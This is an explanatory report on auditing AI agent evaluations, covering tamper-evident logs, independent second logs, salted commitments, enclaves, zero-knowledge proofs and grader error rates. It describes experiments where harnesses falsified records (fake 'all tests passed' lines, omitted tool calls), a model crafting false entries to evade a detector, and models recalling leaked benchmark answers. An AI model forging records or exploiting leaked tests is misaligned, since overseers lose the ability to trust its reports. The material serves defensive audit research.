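*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that combines these protections, using signatures, RFC 3161 timestamps and an append-only log. The recorder distinguishes what each protection shows and can report a record as intact but not trusted. By default, if it has an error, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. This keeps a faulty recorder from halting the business, but it also means events can be missing from the record even when nobody has been dishonest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar tool that stores its checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

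### Records that are wrong from the start

*Hearsay* (Dai et al., first released September 2026) tested whether anyone could detect a record that was false or incomplete when the harness wrote it. None of the sixteen agent frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and only three kept even an append-only log.

The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain and made it write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never produced. All 28 records passed hash-chain verification because the harness had computed the hashes from the false records.

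Another harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any tampering. When the model's reply contained several tool calls, SWE-agent rejected it, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, the saved records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, for this and similar reasons. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had a separate log.

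Careful reading was a poor substitute for such a log. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records, then asked three language models and a panel of people to identify the altered records.

| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

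Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more only by also flagging far more of the unaltered records. The researchers had refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably identify them even when shown the original alongside, so readers would probably catch more of a careless forger's changes.

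A second writer did much better. The researchers placed it at two points that no harness can avoid: where the harness exchanges messages with the model, and where it starts programs and changes files. A program then compared the second writer's log with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the log as an omission and anything found only in the record as an addition or a change.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting records from 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It also found that 15 of the clean records were missing tool calls, which SWE-agent had in fact omitted. One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness had never sent that result back to the model, so the log of model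 traffic did not contain its text.

Another experiment showed that the second writer's location matters. The harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it and wrote the same false result in its own record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The log of programs still held the test program's own exit code, which signals success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. At the bank, a harness could likewise give the grader altered copies of the customer's records. The grader's log would then contain the altered copies, and only the customer database could show that they were wrong.

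The researchers also gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add 100 false entries that would escape detection. The comparison caught all 65 entries with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a one-line repair, and the repaired version caught all 50 in the second round. These results come from five harnesses doing programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer or different work may reveal other gaps.

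Comparing repeated runs cannot reveal an omission that all their records share. Khatchadourian demonstrated this in *DFAH-Bench* with 48 runs of two small models on arithmetic tasks. He deleted the first tool call from each of the resulting records and, in a separate test, deleted all the calls. The records still agreed perfectly with one another, and a format check accepted every one. A check for required tools flagged only 24 of the 48 records in each test, because the tasks in the other 24 did not require any tools. Only a comparison with a separate list of completed calls flagged all 48, and it flagged none of the unaltered records.

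That list was separate from the main record but not fully independent of it, because the same running program produced both. A fault in the program could have removed a call from both records. Khatchadourian says he has not tested observation from outside the program.

### A second writer for the bank

These results support the rule that a component outside the evaluated party's control must keep a second record of the same events. More signatures cannot replace that record. Zhao and colleagues prove that even independent checkpoints of a party's own entries cannot establish completeness, because an event the party left out does not change any checkpoint.

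Who counts as the evaluated party depends on the dispute. If the reviewer doubts the team that built the AI system, records kept by other teams at the bank may be enough. If a customer or regulator doubts the bank, someone outside the bank has to keep at least one record. The bank could use the following sources.

| Event | Second record | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The system looks up 23 bank records | The customer database's own log and stored versions | A record that the system read but the harness left out, or text that changed on the way to the grader |
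| The grader scores the summary | The grader's log, kept by the model-risk team | An unreported attempt, or a score other than 0.91 |
| The analyst receives the summary | The alert-handling system's log | A different text on the analyst's screen |
| The monitoring software raises an alert | The software's own list of alerts | Alerts with no output check on record |
| The bank adds entries to its chain | Hourly checkpoints held by the outside auditor | Entries that someone changed or deleted after a checkpoint |

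The grader's log is most useful for checking the 0.91 score. The replay record lists two grader calls. If the grader's log contained a third, with a score of 0.79, the reviewer would know that the record had left out a failed attempt. The reviewer could not learn this from the harness's record alone.

An organisation that rents its model may also be able to check its log against the model provider's stored copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched their log exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of the calls, so an organisation can't rely on the provider's copies being complete. The bank runs its own model and has no such outside copy.

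### Cost and collusion

The computing overhead is small. In the GPT-5.5 test, the information needed for the comparison took up 1.08 times as much storage as the harness records. The researchers' software used 2.78 times as much, mainly because it kept the new copies when two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Logging delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format.

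Staff time will probably cost more. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of the flags had the same harmless cause, and adding exceptions reduced the number to one. The bank should expect to make similar adjustments and finish them before a dispute arises. It should also date every exception, because one added during an investigation could hide the event in question.

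A second log creates another copy of sensitive customer data, so the bank should restrict who can read it. The outside auditor needs only the checkpoints, which contain no readable text. Hashing individual scores would be less private, because there are only 101 possible scores from 0.00 to 1.00 and anyone could hash them all to find the match. Abak warns about this kind of guessing and suggests adding secret random data before hashing where it is a concern.

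The bank must also decide what happens when the second writer fails. If summaries keep reaching analysts, some checks will have no independent record, but if the system stops, alerts will pile up. A reasonable compromise would be to deliver the summary with a clear warning that no second record exists, and require a fuller human review before anyone dismisses the alert.

Two writers are useful only if one person cannot control both. In the first runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited a database connection that would have let it add entries under the second writer's name, though none of the harnesses did so. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the writers separate accounts and blocked every network route except the one they logged. The bank would need similar separation, and the head of the AI team should not administer the grader's log.

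People who control the two logs can still agree to falsify both in the same way, but outside checkpoints limit when they can do it. Once the auditor holds the checkpoint for 4 March, anyone who changes that day's entries in November must also get the auditor to replace the checkpoint, or the altered chain will not match it. The checkpoint would not expose staff who had agreed to falsify both logs before it was made. Because the bank pays its auditor, a sceptical court may give more weight to a public log or to a witness that the other side accepts.

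Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence that a particular program produced a score, which reduces the need to trust the bank's staff. But neither would reveal an extra check that the bank ran and left out of the record, and a second writer cannot record what it does not observe. If the analyst had pasted the alert into a chatbot on a personal phone before closing the alert, the bank's logs could all be consistent with each other and still omit what had influenced the decision.

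## Proving a result without disclosing confidential data

A second writer helps show that the March record is honest, but to replay it a reviewer still needs the model, the test items and the input. An outside reviewer may not be allowed to have any of them. Companies guard a model's weights because they are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. Test items lose their value once a developer has them, since the developer may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The input may contain personal data, as the 23 records about the bank's customer do.

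The bank could commit to the data now and show them to an appointed auditor later. It could instead run the evaluation on hardware that signs a statement of what ran, or produce a mathematical proof of the result. These options differ in cost and in whom the reviewer has to trust.

### Committing now and disclosing later

The option that takes the least work uses the commitments described by Kroll and colleagues, which act like sealed envelopes. On 4 March, the bank computes a commitment to each confidential item, such as the weights, the grader's prompt, the retrieved records and the summary, and gives the commitments to an outside party. In November, it shows the items to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The auditor checks each item against its commitment, re-scores the summary and publishes only the finding.

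*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring such a commitment before anyone acts on an AI output. The user commits to the query, the rules, the output, the version of the checking program, the time and a formal proof that the output follows the rules. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. The method covers only rules that a computer can decide mechanically, such as those for calculating a tax. It could prove that 0.91 meets a threshold of 0.85, but not that the bank's records support a summary written in ordinary prose.

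A plain hash is a poor commitment when the content is easy to guess. The bank's score has only 101 possible values, and the system's recommendation on alert 55213 has only three. An eight-digit account number has 100 million, but an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes.

The bank prevents this by generating a long, secret random number for each item, called a *salt*, and hashing it together with the content. With a 128-bit salt, someone testing the guess "dismiss" would have to try it with up to 2¹²⁸ salts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. To open the commitment, the bank gives the auditor both the content and the salt. It still cannot pass off "escalate" as the original content.

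The salt must stay out of the published record, because anyone who has it can test guesses against the hash. Each item also needs its own salt. If the bank used the same salt for every item, every "dismiss" would have the same hash, and opening one commitment would reveal the salt needed to guess the others. Abak adds that nobody should put salted hashes into fields that a protocol defines as plain hashes without saying so, since that changes what the field means.

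### Redaction and deletion

Salted hashes also let the bank disclose part of a record. The bank hashes each field with its own salt, then hashes the list of results to get one hash for the whole record. To hide the customer's name, it gives the auditor the hash of that field in place of the name and salt. The auditor hashes the other fields, adds the supplied hash to the list, and checks that the hash of the list matches the March commitment. The bank has to hash the fields separately when it creates the record, because if it hashed the whole text at once, removing the name would make the check fail.

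An auditor can verify a redacted record but may not be able to replay it faithfully, because the grader originally scored text containing the real names and account numbers. Khatchadourian found that automatic gates changed some decisions when he altered only identifiers and layout. Using consistent invented names would keep the text readable, but the replay would still score a different text.

Deletion has a larger effect. Suppose the bank erases the summary and the 23 records because a retention period has ended or the customer has a right to erasure. If the bank followed Abak's advice to keep sensitive content outside the record and refer to it by hash, the hash chain can still be verified. A reader can confirm that the bank recorded a score of 0.91 for text with a particular hash, but nobody can re-score that text or replay the process.

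Deleting data does less harm to the system evaluation. The bank could erase the text of all 500 alerts and still let someone recount the 480 agreements, because a recount needs only the system's answer and the experts' label for each alert. But nobody could then run the system on those alerts again or check whether a label was right.

The bank should delete the salts along with the content, because anyone who later obtained a salt could recover an erased account number by guessing. It should also log the date of and reason for each deletion, so that readers do not mistake a missing file for concealment. If it expects a dispute, it could have an independent party re-score the summary before the deletion and sign the result. That score would outlast the data, but readers would have to trust that party.

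### Running the evaluation in attested hardware

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs there. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the key's signatures. An evaluation then has five steps:

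1. The enclave starts, and each layer of its software hashes the next one before handing over control.
2. The chip signs a report, called an *attestation*, that contains these hashes, a new encryption key for the enclave, and a random number from whoever is checking, which shows that the report is fresh.
3. The model's owner and the evaluator each verify the signature. They compare the hashes with those they get by building the published source code themselves.
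4. The owner encrypts the weights for the enclave and sends them, and the evaluator does the same with the test items and scoring code.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the test items.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The design also has each reply the model gives after the audit come with an attestation that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its audit score. At the bank, this would have shown that the March summary came from the same model that agreed with the experts on 480 alerts.

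The prototype was slow because those enclaves could not use a GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of the ordinary cores. The researchers also had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight because memory was limited. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the GPU, so a signed score for a compressed model is only indirect evidence about the full one.

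Newer GPUs can avoid most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced the throughput of Nvidia's B200 by 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and measured only speed, not resistance to attack.

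In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first such test to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The design kept the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI, but AVERI had to accept some gaps. It could not inspect all the code, because the model used proprietary components. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because its build uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the company that owned the model and hosted the machine also helped to check the evidence. Trask and colleagues plan to address these gaps. They say legal agreements and code review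 are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

Any enclave's security depends on its manufacturer and on the secrecy of the chip's keys. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes a trend towards faster designs that give up resistance to physical attacks. That matters if the bank is under suspicion and the machine is in its own data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation on different makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But each additional enclave is another place from which the weights or test items could leak.

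The same hardware can support a check on a single output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for funding agencies that want to hide their scoring criteria from applicants. For each application, the enclave signs a bundle containing the AI's assessment, a trusted timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input, and the model and criteria. An auditor compares the bundle with a list of approved versions that the agency committed to when it adopted its policy. The auditor can thus confirm, without reading the criteria, that the agency used the approved ones. Bicakci prefers that someone other than the agency hold the list.

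The bank could protect its grader's prompt this way, but only if it runs the original check inside an enclave. An enclave used in November cannot attest to what an ordinary server did in March. It could, however, re-score the stored summary, giving an outside expert a trustworthy new score without revealing the customer's data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover show that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing secret inputs, and it does not require trusted hardware. Software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between polynomials. The prover commits to the weights and all intermediate values before learning where the checker will test the equations. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the checker picks one of two billion points at random, a false equation has at most a one in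 20 million chance of passing. Further checks make the risk negligible. Random masks keep the values the checker sees from revealing the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole evaluations. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth between prover and checker. The provider runs the model on every test item and proves that the committed weights produced each answer. Anyone can then calculate the score from the answers, or the provider can keep the answers private and add a proof of the score alone. A user who later doubts an output can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produced it. The provider can deliver outputs immediately and compute the proofs afterwards if it saves the data they require.

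Their largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, and proving one inference took 46 minutes and a key file of 219 gigabytes. Proofs for much larger models are now possible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token.

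| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one inference | yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 s for 512 tokens (estimate) | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | yes |

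In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, while Sable proves a whole sequence at once. At Sable's speed, proving the answers to 500 alerts of 4,096 tokens each would take one GPU about 13 hours and cost about $32. Speeds like this depend on specialised GPU software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large on an ordinary processor took almost nine minutes.

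Sable and FlashProve are faster, but because ordinary rounding varies from run to run, they prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. A proof would therefore cover the March summary only if the bank had been using the whole-number version in March. Solberg warns that Sable's proofs gradually leak information, enough to expose secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

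By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's most likely next one. That might be enough for a grader that answers "yes" or "no", but not for a long summary written with some randomness. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but it does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit but stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

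In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test items, so nobody can tune the model to the test. But the developer then receives the items, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them on later models. Liang and colleagues calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of each operation on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up some secrecy for speed. The provider commits to the whole calculation but reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network, so the checker sees only part of the calculation and learns some of the weights. Checking the proof takes about 12 milliseconds. Creating it also takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier zero-knowledge system on Llama-2-7B.

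### Valid proofs of weak tests

An enclave or a proof can establish which computation ran, but not whether the test was suitable. If the bank's grader does not check for omissions, an enclave will still sign its score of 0.91, and a zero-knowledge proof of that score will still verify. South and colleagues call such an attestation "only as useful as the evaluation itself". These methods also do not show that the harness sent the enclave complete records.

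A weak test can be harder to recognise when its items are secret. A reader who knows nothing about the items can use the scores to compare two models on the same test, but cannot tell what a score of 96 percent means. Someone independent therefore has to read at least a sample of the bank's 500 alerts, even if an enclave hides the rest from everyone else.

A proof of one result also does not reveal unreported attempts. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. The company could have attached a valid proof to that score without disclosing the other 26.

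## Judging how much a passed evaluation is worth

Even a true, complete and repeatable record may describe a weak evaluation. Suppose a second writer's log confirms the bank's March record and every re-scoring gives 0.91. The reviewer then knows that the grader passed the summary and that the system agreed with the experts on 480 of 500 alerts. The more often a bad summary or a bad system would have produced the same result, the less that result should have reassured the analyst.

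### The same score as a rule that dismisses everything

The experts judged that 20 of the 500 past alerts needed escalation and that the bank could dismiss the other 480. The bank kept the system's answer on each alert, so the reviewer can break down the total.

| | Needed escalation | Could be dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answered "escalate" | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| System answered "dismiss" | 8 | 468 | 476 |
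| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The system was right on 12 + 468 = 480 alerts, or 96 percent. A rule that dismissed every alert unread would also score 96 percent, because it would be wrong on the 20 and right on the other 480. A trivial method like this, used for comparison, is called a *baseline*.

The system is still better than the baseline in one way, because it caught 12 alerts that the baseline would have missed. It also raised 12 false alarms, but most banks would accept that trade. The agreement rate gives both kinds of error the same weight, and 96 percent of the alerts were ones to dismiss, so the rate mostly reflects the easy part of the job. The system missed 40 percent of the alerts that mattered most. That figure is rough, because with only 20 such alerts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 39 to 78 percent.

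For the March decision, the reviewer should look at the 476 alerts that the system recommended dismissing. It was wrong on 8 of them, or 1.7 percent. A recommendation to dismiss therefore lowers the chance that a similar alert needs escalation from 4 percent, the rate among all 500 alerts, to 1.7 percent. Analysts who followed every recommendation on 2,000 similar alerts would close about 32 that they should have escalated.

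Another measure would have given a different impression. *Precision* is the share of the system's escalations that were right, here 12 of 24, and *recall* is the share of the necessary escalations that it made, 12 of 20. The *F1 score* combines them:

2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55

The rule that dismisses everything scores 0 on this measure, and a rule that escalates everything scores 0.08. So the same 500 answers make the bank's system look no better than a useless rule on one measure and far better on another.

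### What a pass from the grader adds

The output check needs a similar calculation. A summary is sound if the bank's records support it and it omits nothing that should change the decision. Suppose 90 percent of the system's summaries are sound, and the grader passes 95 percent of sound summaries and 40 percent of unsound ones. The 40 percent figure is plausible because this grader does not check for omissions.

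Out of 1,000 summaries, 900 are sound and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are unsound and 40 of those pass. Bayes' rule gives the share of passing summaries that are sound:

855 / (855 + 40) = 95.5 percent

Before the check, the analyst might have been 90 percent confident that the summary was sound. The pass would raise that confidence to 95.5 percent. If the grader passed only 5 percent of unsound summaries, the pass would raise it to 855 / 860, or 99.4 percent.

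The effect is often easier to see in odds. Sound summaries outnumber unsound ones by 9 to 1, and a pass multiplies those odds by the pass rate for sound summaries divided by the pass rate for unsound ones. This ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, for the weaker grader and 19 for the better one. A grader that passes nearly everything has a ratio close to 1, so its passes carry almost no information.

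Allowing repeated attempts makes a pass even weaker evidence that a summary is sound. Suppose the bank's software can resubmit a failed summary for up to four gradings, and the grader's errors are independent each time. An unsound summary fails all four with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so about 87 percent of unsound summaries eventually pass, along with nearly all the sound ones.

| Grader and rule | Sound summaries that pass, of 900 | Unsound summaries that pass, of 100 | Share of passes that are sound |
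|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 40% of unsound summaries, one grading | 855 | 40 | 95.5% |
| Passes 5% of unsound summaries, one grading | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Passes 40% of unsound summaries, up to four gradings | 900 | 87 | 91.2% |

With four gradings, the check raises the analyst's confidence by about one percentage point. This is the worst case, because it assumes that the grader's errors are independent. If the grader overlooks the same missing payment every time, its false-pass rate stays at 40 percent however often the software repeats the grading. The bank's March record lists one summary and one grading that returned a score, so the first row applies, provided the bank has measured the grader's error rates.

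### Measuring the grader's errors

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines that use a language model as grader either treat its verdicts as correct or apply rough corrections, such as averaging over several prompts.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula that relates a grader's pass rate to the true share of sound outputs. The expected pass rate is the share of sound outputs times the rate at which they pass, plus the share of unsound outputs times the rate at which those pass. For the bank this is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5 percent. That happens to be close to the true 90 percent because, in every 1,000 summaries, the 45 sound ones that fail nearly cancel the 40 unsound ones that pass. But if a bad prompt change cut the share of sound summaries to 60 percent, the pass rate would fall only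 to 73 percent, which is little more than half of the true drop.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a grader that passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones. By the same formula, a system that got everything wrong would score 30 percent with this grader, and a perfect system would score 90 percent. The paper's remedy is to have people label a set of outputs that the grader has also scored, estimate the two error rates from that set, and solve the formula for the true share. For the bank, that means subtracting 0.40 from the pass rate and dividing the result by 0.55.

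Experts must label many summaries to estimate the grader's false-pass rate precisely, because unsound summaries are rare. If they labelled 500 randomly chosen summaries, they would find about 50 unsound ones. If the grader had passed 20 of those 50, its false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 percent. Even if the bank knew the other figures exactly, its confidence that a passed summary is sound could then be anywhere from about 94 to 97 percent.

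Experts also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the measured rates describe how often the grader agrees with the labeller, not how often it is right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 summaries, the experts recognise all 100 unsound ones but wrongly mark 5 percent of the 900 sound ones as unsound, which makes 145 marked unsound in total. The better grader, which passes only 5 percent of unsound summaries, passes 5 of the 100 that really are unsound and about 43 of the 45 that are not, so its measured false-pass rate is 33 percent. The bank might then replace a good grader because of its own experts' mistakes. If the bank knows the experts' error rates, it can correct for them, but the correction assumes that experts and grader err independently, and a confusing case may well mislead both.

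One pair of error rates may also be too few to describe a grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* warns that graders can be more reliable on some parts of a test set than on others. A grader might catch nearly every wrong date but almost no missing payments, and its average error rate would be inaccurate for both.

A grader's consistency is no substitute for these measurements. Khatchadourian ran two automatic gates three times on each of 108 constructed banking cases, and the results show that consistency and correctness can differ widely. He wrote explicit rules for when the assistant's next action was permitted, and built each situation in three versions: one where the rules allowed the action, one where they forbade it, and one where a necessary fact was missing, so the gate should have called for review.

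| Result on the constructed cases | General language model | Gate choosing from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with its own most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Cases with the same kind of wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Forbidden actions allowed | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
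| Permitted actions blocked | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The fixed-list gate was the more repeatable of the two but far less accurate. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it never allowed a forbidden action and not mention its lower accuracy.

In a separate test, Khatchadourian gave both gates variations of a request for a referral bonus with an expiry date. The fixed-list gate allowed all 40 requests that lacked today's date. When the input showed that the offer had expired, it allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the assistant's reasons and 1 of 20 that didn't. Removing the reasons also shortened the input, so the test does not establish that their content made the difference. The result is still a reason for the bank to check whether its grader scores a summary differently when it can read the writing model's reasoning. Khatchadourian wrote the rules and cases himself, and no outside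 banking expert has reviewed them, so the error rates are weak evidence about gates in real banks.

### Tests that measure something else

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 papers that present tests of language models at leading conferences. It warns that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and offers a checklist for people designing new tests.

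*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing AI agents, contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. In one task, a method has to find the permissions that an agent has but does not need. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports a rerun of this task with every software version fixed, and the output matched the original byte for byte. One method, which combines five simple rules, had an F1 score of 0.654. The replay succeeded, but a reader can learn much more about the method from its results on each source.

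| Source of configurations | Flag every permission | Five rules combined |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources together | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The pooled score is 0.654, but scores on individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of the sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. The baseline score from flagging everything varies from 0.154 to 0.763 because unnecessary permissions are far more common in some sources than in others, so a score of 0.64 is poor on mcp but would be very good on n8n.

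Even the 0.961 score is suspect, because the injecagent configurations always list the permission that the agent needs first. A rule that uses only the order of the list finds all 510 unnecessary permissions there with no false alarms. A high score on this source may therefore reflect how the data set was built. Zhao, Li and colleagues found the shortcut in their own data because they had kept a note of each record's source and how it was labelled.

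The labels differ in quality too. For sweagent, a permission counted as unnecessary if the agent had not used it in one recorded run, although the agent might need it in another. For three of the sources, language models supplied the labels, and a permission counted as unnecessary only if two models agreed. If either of those models took the test, it would catch every such permission because it had helped write the answers. A bank would have the same problem if it evaluated a model on test alerts that the model had labeled.

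Faulty tasks can also make a system look worse than it is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost no agent completed and that better agents failed more often, then had language models read the complete logs and checked the results by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy; in eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous; and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, the average rate of completing a task five times in a row was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. This implies a rate of only about 1.6 percent on the faulty tasks, so they lowered the models' scores while revealing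 almost nothing about the models.

### Baselines for open-ended work

A baseline is easy to find for transaction alerts. It is harder to find when an AI agent does research and reports a result, because nobody knows in advance what a low-effort method would achieve. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out, the Discovery Certification Protocol. Before the agent starts, someone registers the model, the budget, the information it may use and the rules for judging the result. The result must then pass two gates, with an optional third.

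1. It must beat a baseline by a useful margin on data that the agent has not seen.
2. Fresh agents get the same model, budget and starting information, and every web page the original agent read. They do not get its experimental results or any new measurements. If one of them produces anything valid that scores about as well, by whatever method, the claim that the result needed the research fails.
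3. Pairs of agents continue from the same point in the work. One of each pair receives true feedback from its experiments and the other receives neutral messages, which tests whether the feedback helped.

If none of *n* fresh agents succeeds, another one probably has only a small chance of succeeding. With an error allowance of 1 percent, the upper bound on that chance is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). For 96 agents this is 0.0468, just below the limit of 0.05 that Ning and colleagues had set.

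They applied this to two real data sets, on yacht design and radar signals. The agent had to estimate how well 16 versions of a data-analysis method would perform. None of the 96 fresh agents came near the original result on either task, so both results passed the second gate. This test was not hard to pass, because the original agent had to guess only six of the 16 values, while the fresh agents had to guess 14. All the agents knew two values, and the original agent had also been allowed to measure eight others, which the evaluator copied into its answer.

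The third gate was inconclusive for both. When agents received true feedback, only 9 of 30 reached the original score on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task. Although a program can recompute the protocol's decision from the stored records and get the same answer every time, repeating the research on the yacht data would usually not reach the original score. Ning and colleagues ran all the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority.

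### Leaked test items

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The clearest recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model must repair the code without seeing the tests used to check the repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the benchmark's tasks had leaked into models' training. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns to draw out details they could know only from training. Each could reproduce the original human repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID, and included the correct line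 numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was another sign of leaks. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved reliably. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or at least 16 percent of the whole set. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a function with a particular name that the task had not mentioned. Such faults make leaks a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the official answer has an advantage when a test rejects other correct answers.

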